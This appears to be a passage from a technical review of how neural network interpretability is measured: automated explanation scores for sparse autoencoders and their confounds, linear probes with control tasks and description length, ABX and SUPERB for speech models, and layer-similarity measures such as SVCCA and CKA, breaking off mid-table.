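*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated interpretability score as one of eight measures. The others cover how well an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, whether a few of its features can detect a known concept, and whether researchers can use its features to remove particular knowledge or a misleading correlation. Reporting several measures makes it harder for an autoencoder to score well on explanations alone. But SAEBench ranks autoencoders, and ranking the networks they are attached to raises further problems.

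### What else can change the score

Scores fell sharply when Bills and colleagues explained larger networks. Larger networks may have less understandable units, but OpenAI also suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. The average score rose with the explainer's ability, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. A low score can therefore mean that the explainer missed a pattern, and a stronger explainer might narrow or even reverse a gap between two networks. EleutherAI found that scores for the same explanation also depended on the scorer's size.

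The choice of text can also change the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on random text alone than on the usual mix of top-activating and random text. Autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives on random text.

The choice of text also determines which features researchers can score. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B never activated in 10 million tokens of web text. With a collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never activated. On the web text, about 30% of its features activated 200 times or fewer, compared with around 10% in a 16,000-feature autoencoder for the same network. A study that drops features with too few examples would therefore drop far more from the larger autoencoder.

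More specific features also tend to score higher, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). This may be partly because their examples have more in common, which makes the features easier to describe. A network with narrower features could therefore score higher on this measure even if those features are no more useful.

Rare features are also hard to score. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, 20 random excerpts of 32 tokens have only about a 6% chance of containing an activation. Researchers therefore add activating excerpts, but the test then no longer resembles ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using an explanation accepts 90% of activating excerpts and 5% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. Two thirds of the excerpts it accepts are correct if one excerpt in ten activates the feature, but fewer than 2%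 are correct if one in 1,000 does. Two networks can therefore have the same average score even though the explanations for one of them would be nearly useless for finding its features in ordinary text.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the score depends on the network having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of language networks with published versions from before and after training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size they trained autoencoders on several variants:

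- the ordinary trained network;
- the network at its random starting point;
- the trained network with its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance, in one version including the token embeddings and in another leaving them as trained;
- a control in which every token received a fresh random embedding each time it appeared, so that a word had no consistent representation.

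Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 sampled features per autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random variants overlapped across layers, and only the control scored near chance. The gap was clearer in the smallest networks, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

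The scores may still be correct. A random network passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates only on "cat", which is easy to explain although training did not create it. Heap and colleagues looked for such single-token features by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, as would be expected if features became more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not show the same increase.

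The 50% expected from guessing is therefore the wrong baseline, as in the forced-choice test on images. Each network needs its own untrained control, because the random variants scored higher in larger networks too. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders caused this. Each had 64 times as many features as its layer had dimensions, so larger networks had larger dictionaries and possibly more specific features. Ranking two networks by raw score could favour the larger one even if neither had been trained.

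Subtracting the control doesn't show how much a network has learned, though, because training can lower the score by replacing single-word features with abstract ones, as it may also do in image networks. Reporting entropy alongside the score would help show when this has happened.

### How much the score depends on the pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when researchers make different but reasonable choices. They studied one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual network, with roughly 250 features in most experiments. They varied the text collection (four), the random draw of activating examples (five), the explainer (two), the wording of the explanation (three paraphrases) and the design of the autoencoder (three). Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity,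 which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on text that expresses the concept.

The table gives the percentage of variance they attributed to each choice, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Score | Text | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
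| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The rows add up to about 100, so they show shares of the variance caused by the five choices and exclude stable differences between features. The autoencoder's design accounted for very little of this variance, though many studies use these scores to compare designs. Some of the effect of text is expected, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores for individual features were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

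For one Pythia feature, five draws of examples led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. This variation must have come largely from the test excerpts. The detection score was 0.65 for all five draws.

Average scores matter more than scores for single features when comparing networks. In Pythia, average simulation scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, while average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Detection averages also differed by only about 0.03 between text collections. Detection can therefore give a fairly steady average, even though it is unreliable for identifying a network's most interpretable features. The study compared autoencoders rather than networks and did not vary the scorer or the layer, so it does not establish a general threshold for a meaningful difference between two networks.

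van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting how stable the results are. Published scores are hard to compare without this, and even scores with the same name can come from different tests. Their version of detection uses the ten excerpts that activate a feature most, whereas EleutherAI's includes weak activations, which are harder to recognise.

### Getting a high score without reading the explanation

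Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way pipelines assemble test examples can reveal the correct answers. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations, stores fuzzing results in which each activating excerpt is a 17-token window cut around the strongest activation. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the strongest activation was on the ninth token in 91.3% of these excerpts. Answering yes whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the explanation, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same examples.

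Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on the non-activating excerpts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. A second rule, which only counts the marks regardless of their exact positions, scored 0.969.

Simulation has a different shortcut. The data from Bills and colleagues lists each unit's five most activating excerpts first. For 400 units, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data. Its success follows from how the correlation *r* breaks down:

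*r* = *r*ᵥ√(1 − η²)√(1 − η̂²) + *r*ᵦηη̂.

Here *r*ᵦ is the correlation between the real and predicted average activations of the excerpts, and *r*ᵥ is the correlation between real and predicted activations within excerpts, after subtracting those averages. η² and η̂² are the shares of the real and predicted variance that lie between excerpts. A rule that predicts the same value throughout each excerpt has η̂ = 1, so the first term disappears and its score is *r*ᵦη. Such a rule can score well by predicting which excerpts are active, even though it doesn't identify which words in them matter.

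A shortcut in the data does not prove that the language models used it. Chen found only 16 examples per scorer where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers rarely followed the mark's position in those examples. A test with one scorer also did not show that the position cue changed the ranking of features. The clearest check is to give each feature another feature's explanation. On excerpts cut at random positions from ordinary text, that scorer had a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The correlations for a smaller open model were 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were evidently using the explanations.

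A shortcut distorts a comparison of networks most when it is stronger in one of them. Position is a weaker clue to a feature that is active throughout a passage than to one that responds to a single word. Running the shuffled test on both networks would show whether such clues are equally strong in their examples.

### Polysemantic and redundant features behind a good average

An average interpretability score usually gives every feature the same weight, although some features are active far more than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure this difference with dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on an input. If the only three features active on an input have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their interpretability scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.80 and the dominance-weighted average is 0.72.

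Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features. The ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and for more than 30% in some autoencoders. The most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest. A random sample of 100 features would usually miss them, so a network could score well even if the features that make up much of its representation were hard to explain.

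Dominant features were also more redundant, meaning that their directions nearly coincided with those of other features. A standard score doesn't penalise this, so two features that both respond to dates can each have an excellent explanation even though both explanations describe the same concept. Polysemantic features can also go undetected if their meanings are rare. In one of Zhang and Wang's examples, a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. A random test sample will probably contain neither, in which case it can't show that an explanation mentioning only one is incomplete.

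One proposal is to judge a dictionary on five criteria together: each feature has one meaning, no two features share a meaning, the features cover what the layer represents, every feature is used, and only a few are active at once. Weighting by dominance is a sensible addition for comparing networks, but a feature's share of activation can differ from its effect on the output.

### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer a network better?

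Features can be used for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a layer's activations while the network generates text, so that the text moves towards a topic such as cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 30 autoencoders for each of three networks, one for each combination of five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

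They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by the total number of pairs. Thirty autoencoders make 435 pairs.

| Network | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.218 | about 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.458 | about 73% |
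| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | about 65% |

The percentages follow from tau if there are no ties. The result for Gemma-2-2B was not statistically significant, and tau for all 90 autoencoders together was 0.298. Choosing the more interpretable of two autoencoders is therefore only slightly better for steering than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues improved steering by selecting features that strongly changed the network's next-token predictions, but with these features the relationship between interpretability and steering disappeared and in some cases became negative.

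These results concern autoencoders within a network, and three networks are too few to show whether a network that scores higher on interpretability is easier to steer. Anyone making that claim would need to measure steering directly.

### Comparing two networks with the same pipeline

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses one pipeline to compare the units of a sparse network, in which only the most active units pass on a signal, with those of ordinary, dense networks. For each of 100 random units per network, GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation and used it to classify 20 new excerpts, half of which activated the unit. The sparse network scored 0.866, a dense network with the same prediction error scored 0.605, and a dense network of the same width scored 0.667. Guessing would score 0.500. Because the pipeline scores units directly, the differences also cannot come from an autoencoder.

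The gap of about 0.2 is much larger than the changes in average detection scores that van der Ben and colleagues found between draws or text collections, although the tests are not identical. Matching on prediction error and width rules out both as explanations for the gap. Testing an untrained sparse network would show how much of the advantage comes from the activation rule alone. Units that are active less often may also be easier to tell apart from silent ones, so it would help to compare units with similar activation frequencies.

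For autoencoder features, a sound comparison would use the same text, explainer, scorer and method of choosing examples for both networks, with several draws. Each network would also need an untrained copy with its own autoencoder, and a test with shuffled explanations. Invented scores show how these controls can change the conclusion:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, correct explanations | 0.80 | 0.74 |
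| Trained, shuffled explanations | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Untrained, correct explanations | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Network A's raw score is 0.06 higher than Network B's. The networks are about equal when measured against the shuffled-explanation control, scoring 0.22 and 0.23 above it. Training raised the score by 0.04 in A and 0.14 in B. These results would support the claim that A's features are slightly easier to explain under this pipeline, but not the claim that A learned more explainable features during training.

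Using different kinds of untrained copy as controls for A and B could create a difference by itself. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with re-randomised weights resembled the trained network more closely than the network at its actual starting point did, possibly because re-randomising preserved the size of the weights. If the networks have different widths, researchers also have to choose whether the autoencoders should have the same number of features or the same number per dimension, and a ranking that holds under both is more convincing. Comparing two stages in the training of one network avoids many of these choices, because both stages have the same width, tokeniser and untrained starting point.

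## Measuring what can be read out of a representation

Scores for units and features depend on how a researcher divides a layer into parts. A probe instead uses all of a layer's activations to predict a chosen property, such as part of speech, phoneme or object class. Rotating the layer's activations does not change how well the best linear probe can perform, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match.

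### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Freeze the network and run labelled inputs through it.
2. Record the activations *h* of one layer for each input.
3. Train a classifier *p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*), adjusting only *W* and *b*. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.
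4. Report the classifier's accuracy on inputs it has not seen.

For the 64-unit layer of the small image network and ten classes, *W* has 640 numbers and *b* has ten.

Alain and Bengio applied such probes to ResNet-50, with ImageNet's classes as the property. The error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Deeper layers cannot hold more information about the photograph than the pixels do, since the network computes each layer from the ones below it, so the falling error shows that the class becomes easier for a linear classifier to read. Any two networks that preserved all the information in their input would get the same score from an unlimited probe, so a probe score only has meaning relative to a particular kind of probe.

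A probe's error should be compared with its error on an untrained network, not with guessing. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Wide layers and powerful probes

A wider layer gives a probe more inputs. In the ResNet-50 experiment, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, which left the probe 256 inputs at the first block and 2,048 at the last. Width explains at most part of the drop in the probe's error, which fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels. But two networks often differ in width at every layer. A linear probe on 64 units can fit any yes-or-no labels for 65 photographs, and one on 1,024 units can do so for 1,025, unless the photographs' activations all lie on one hyperplane. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's score is meaningless once the probe overfits in this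 way, and suggest reducing the number of inputs.

A more powerful probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language network from 2018 that has two layers above its word embeddings. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "run" might count as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise which word has which tag. They define

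selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, did not make the second probe more selective.

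Selectivity can reverse a ranking. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that passed ELMo's word embeddings through layers with random weights. With the linear probe, the results were:

| Representation | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer were barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, and slightly less accurate when the probe had a hidden layer (97.0% against 97.1%). But the second layer had higher selectivity than either the untrained network or ELMo's first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on those two get more of their accuracy from recognising individual words. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its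 second, and the two layers were about equally selective with the simplest probe.

Researchers still use this control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech probes, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags. Its selectivity was 19.8, the lowest of the probes tested by this measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

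The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that success on the control comes only from the probe. A representation that clearly preserves the identity of the word it came from makes random tags easier to learn. If two networks encode parts of speech equally well but one preserves word identity better, that network gets the lower selectivity score.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

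Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the effort a probe needs to become accurate. Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe that they share gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for *p* = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for *p* = 0.9. Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total also has to cover the cost of giving him one. One method, the online code, does this indirectly:

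1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without a probe, using log₂ *K* bits for each label when there are *K* classes.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the next block of labels.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

The description length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1),

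where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. A probe that needs many examples wastes bits on the early blocks.

In this invented example, a researcher uses 1,000 photographs to train a probe on each of two networks to predict whether a photograph contains a wheel. After training on all 1,000, both probes classify 95% of new photographs correctly. The table shows the number of bits needed to send the labels.

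| Photographs | Probe trained on | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | the first 100 | 40 | 90 |
| 201–400 | the first 200 | 60 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | the first 400 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | | 350 | 490 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits. The networks' probes are equally accurate, but network A's description length is 140 bits shorter because its probe learns to recognise wheels from fewer examples.

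Voita and Titov found a similar near-tie between ELMo's layers. Probes for part of speech were 97.5% accurate on the first layer and 97.3% on the second, but which layer scored higher depended on the probe's random starting weights. The description lengths were 96 and 115 kilobits, and the first layer's was always shorter. On the word embeddings below these layers, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Eight of ten versions of the probe were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter description length for them.

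Description length also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second part-of-speech experiment, the first layer of the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8% and a description length of 192 kilobits, while a version with random layers had 95.7% and 294 kilobits.

Small differences in description length are less reliable. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which adds the cost of sending the probe's weights to the cost of sending the labels:

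*L* = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(label | representation)].

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, KL measures in bits how far β has moved from α, and E is an average over weights drawn from β. The two codes gave the same ranking of ELMo's layers for most tasks. But for recognising names of people and places, the variational code was shorter for the first layer (27 kilobits against 30) and the online code was shorter for the second (26 against 27). For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version of the second layer than for the trained one.

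Description length and selectivity also lead to different conclusions about which ELMo layer is better for part of speech, although both studies used the same network and the same collection of text. The second layer has higher selectivity, but the first has a shorter description length, probably because it preserves word identity better. This helps a probe learn the real tags quickly, which shortens the description, but also helps it memorise random tags, which lowers selectivity. Description length is therefore more useful for finding which layer makes parts of speech easier to read, while selectivity is more useful for finding how much the probe's success depends on more than recognising the word.

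### Comparing speech sounds without training a probe

The ABX test avoids the choice of probe by using only distances within a representation. *A* and *X* are different recordings from one category, and *B* is a recording from another. The representation passes if *X* is closer to *A* than to *B*. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, define the score for a set of such triples as

*D* = (number with *d*(*a*, *x*) < *d*(*b*, *x*) + half the number of ties) / number of triples,

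and report the error rate, 1 − *D*. An error rate of 0% is perfect and 50% is chance.

The usual test for speech compares sequences of three phonemes that differ only in the middle, such as "aba" and "apa". In the within-speaker version, one person says *A*, *B* and *X*. In the across-speaker version, *A* and *B* come from one speaker and *X* from another, so the representation has to match *X* to the right sound despite the change of speaker. Recordings vary in length, so the method aligns each pair in time and then averages the distance along the alignment.

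ABX works for layers of any width and is insensitive to the overall scale of distances, which *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* (2021) notes can vary between networks. However, it gives most weight to whatever varies most in the representation. Suppose a layer has two units, one for the phoneme and one for the voice, and that *A* = (1, 10), *B* = (−1, 9) and *X* = (1, −10). *X* has the same phoneme as *A*, but its distance is 20 to *A* and about 19.1 to *B*, so the test fails. A linear probe could ignore the second unit and identify the phoneme every time. A network with large differences between voices in its representation can therefore rank low on ABX and high with a linear probe.

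Researchers have used ABX in the Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2015. The series aims to build speech technology for languages that lack enough written text to train on, according to *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (2021). Early editions asked systems to discover units of sound and words from audio alone. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) describes how the 2019 edition added speech synthesis and the 2021 edition added language modelling.

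*The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2020) evaluates language models trained on speech, using ABX for sounds and three other tests for vocabulary, grammar and meaning. None of these tests requires training a classifier. The organisers could not rank the models by how well they predict the next unit, as researchers do for text, because each model learns its own units and the prediction score depends on how finely those units divide the speech.

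ABX scores are comparable only if researchers use the same conditions and the same code. Poli and colleagues found that a widely used earlier implementation cut off the last frame of every recording's representation. The same recordings can also be used to test whether a network separates speakers instead of phonemes. When Poli and colleagues did this, networks whose final layers were trained further to ignore the speaker did worse, as intended. A claim that one network has a better ABX score is therefore incomplete without the category tested. *MauBERT* (2025) tests phonemes and also distinguishes conditions by whether the speaker and the neighbouring sounds stay the same.

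### Ranking speech networks with SUPERB

*SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) ranks speech networks by training the same kinds of probe on each. It has ten tasks covering what someone said, who said it, what they meant and what emotion they expressed. The network stays frozen, and each probe receives a weighted sum of the network's layer outputs, with weights learned for the task. Five tasks use linear probes, but transcription uses a recurrent network with two layers of 1,024 units.

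As a baseline, Yang and colleagues used the same probes on the output of a filterbank, which records the energy in each frequency band and involves no learning. The error rate for recognising phonemes was 82.0% with the filterbank and 5.7% with the network wav2vec 2.0 Base. But five of the learned networks did worse than the filterbank at deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker.

SUPERB's ranking is easy to reproduce with the same probes but much less stable when the probes change. *MiniSUPERB* (2023) cut the computation by over 97% and produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.954 with the original. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) tested nine networks on seven tasks, first with SUPERB's probes or similar ones and then with different ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.97 for transcribing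 English audiobooks, but 0.34 for recognising emotions and 0.15 for transcribing Basque.

The emotion results show how a probe can favour larger networks. Four of the networks have a Base version, which outputs 768 numbers at each moment, and a Large version, which outputs 1,024. The table gives their accuracy with SUPERB's linear probe and with ECAPA-TDNN, a deep network with over 7 million weights.

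| Network | Linear: Base | Linear: Large | ECAPA-TDNN: Base | ECAPA-TDNN: Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 66.4% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 68.4% |
| HuBERT | 67.5% | 71.3% | 78.2% | 71.5% |
| WavLM | 67.1% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| data2vec | 63.0% | 64.1% | 72.0% | 71.3% |

With the linear probe, the Large version does better in all four pairs. With the deeper probe, the Base version does better in three of the four, although the gap for data2vec is very small. Width alone may not explain this, since the Large versions also have more layers. The probes also differ in size, with 3,076 weights in the linear probe for a Base network and 4,100 for a Large one.

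Zaiem and colleagues worry that ranking by simple probes encourages researchers to build needlessly large networks. They argue for larger probes in a longer study, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023). Hewitt and Liang, however, found that a large probe can hide what the representation contributes. Someone building a speech product on a frozen network may reasonably prefer the larger probe, because it resembles the system they will use. But a ranking that holds with both simple and larger probes is much stronger evidence for a claim about what the network has learned.

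### Readable information may go unused

A network can preserve a property without using it. Suppose unit 17 of the small image network records how bright a photograph is, but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe could read the brightness perfectly from this unit, although the unit has no effect on any class score. So a probe result can't show that one network relies on a property more than another does.

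Researchers can test this by removing the property from the layer and running the rest of the network. If *w* is the direction a probe uses, scaled to length 1, and *m* is the layer's average activation, they replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · (*h* − *m*))*w*.

This gives every input the average value along *w* and leaves the other directions unchanged. To estimate how much the network depends on what was removed, we compare the drop in its own accuracy with the drop after removing a random direction. If removing the "wheel" direction lowers accuracy on photographs of cars by 20 percentage points in network A and only one in network B, A evidently relies on that direction more. B might still use wheels, because it could have a second copy of the information elsewhere, much as Yavuz found separate groups of units that could each change an answer.

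*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the network) will succeed. Patches from early in a chain of reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 probes beat the control, which is good evidence that they detect more than position. The difference of 0.02 between the networks is weak evidence that one has more of this information than the other.

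Probing a network with an easy task can miss most of what training changed. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained versions of 12 image networks on pictures of dots. In AlexNet, a linear probe that judged which of two pictures had more dots was right 85.4% of the time with the trained network and 84.5% with the untrained one. Units selective for number were slightly less common after training. Training made a larger difference on a harder task, choosing the picture with the larger proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. The trained network scored 60.6% on this task, and the untrained one scored 49.9%, which is no better than guessing.

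In all 12 networks, training made the directions for number and proportion more distinct. Cho and colleagues then altered the trained networks' activations to move these directions closer together or further apart. This hardly affected how accurately probes could read either quantity, but when the directions were closer, removing one quantity worsened the probes' predictions of the other more. Two networks with equal probe accuracy can therefore differ in how independently they represent two properties. To find out whether the networks themselves use number or proportion, researchers would have to remove those directions and measure the change in the networks' own outputs rather than in the probes' predictions.

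## Measuring how alike two representations are

A probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen, while similarity measures compare whole layers without requiring such a choice. They also don't require matching units across networks, because both networks receive the same inputs and the comparison can match those instead. If 1,000 photographs go through two networks with layers of 64 and 512 units, the result is two tables with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. Each row represents the same photograph in both tables, even though the columns don't correspond. A measure can then check, for example, whether photographs that are close together in one table are also close together in the other.

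### Aligning two layers with SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat a unit as the list of its activations over a dataset. With 1,000 photographs, each unit is one point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a layer is the set of all weighted sums of its units. Their method compares two such sets:

1. For each layer, find the directions along which its activations vary most, and keep just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The rest are mostly noise.
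2. Find the weighted sum of the first layer's directions and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly. Repeat this for new pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This is canonical correlation analysis (CCA).
3. Average the correlations. The number of pairs is the number of directions kept in the smaller layer.

The second step of SVCCA can stretch or rotate either layer to match the other, so the score does not depend on which units carry the information. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare two copies of a small image network and showed that 25 of the directions it found in a 512-unit layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

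Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear transformations, including stretching, cannot tell layers apart once they have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. With 50 photographs and 64 units, for example, such a transformation can turn almost any layer into any other. SVCCA reduces this problem by first discarding some directions, but its result then depends on the cut-off.

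### Deriving CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed using centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare networks. CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two sets of similarities, without fitting one layer to the other.

Let *X* be network A's table of activations, with one row for each input, after subtracting each column's average. Let *Y* be the same for network B. The matrix *XX*ᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows in *X*, which is large and positive when A represents two inputs in a similar way. *YY*ᵀ does the same for B. Both matrices have one row and one column per input, so they are the same size even if the layers are not. Multiplying matching entries and adding up the results gives

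Σᵢⱼ (*XX*ᵀ)ᵢⱼ(*YY*ᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(*XX*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖².

Here tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The total grows if either network's activations are scaled up, so CKA divides it by the norms of the two similarity matrices. Since ‖*XX*ᵀ‖ = ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖, the result is

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It stays the same after reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the layer, multiplying all its activations by the same constant, or adding a constant to a unit. Stretching some directions more than others does change it.

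Suppose network A has a single feature whose activations on four inputs are (1, 1, −1, −1). Network B has that feature and a second one, (1, −1, 1, −1). The columns already average zero, so they need no centering. *Y*ᵀ*X* has the entries 4 and 0, so its squared norm is 16. *X*ᵀ*X* is the single number 4, and *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32. CKA is therefore 16/(4 × √32), or about 0.71.

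If B's second feature is three times as large, the diagonal of *Y*ᵀ*Y* becomes 4 and 36, its norm rises to about 36.2, and CKA falls to 0.11, even though B still contains everything that A has. The table compares CKA with SVCCA and with linear regression, which predicts one network's activations from the other's.

| Size of B's second feature | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
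| SVCCA | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of A's variance predicted from B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of B's variance predicted from A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

SVCCA drops from 1 to 0 because the second feature, at ten times the size, accounts for just over 99% of B's variance, so the first step discards the feature that B shares with A.

CKA and SVCCA are symmetric, so they cannot show which network has learned more. Regression is not symmetric, and in this example it shows that B contains A but A does not contain B. This does not mean that B has learned more, since the results would be the same if B's second feature were noise.

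### Tests of the measures themselves

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a convolutional network trained from different random starting weights. A measure should rate each layer in one copy as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and SVCCA 9.9% or 15.1%, depending on how it combined the correlations. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well and differed much less.

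A measure can pass this test and still miss differences that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least. For each measure, they recorded the point at which the damaged layer became further from the original than the same layer in a copy trained from a different random start. They also trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which was 80% accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

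| Measure | Directions removed before the damage registered | Probe accuracy by then |
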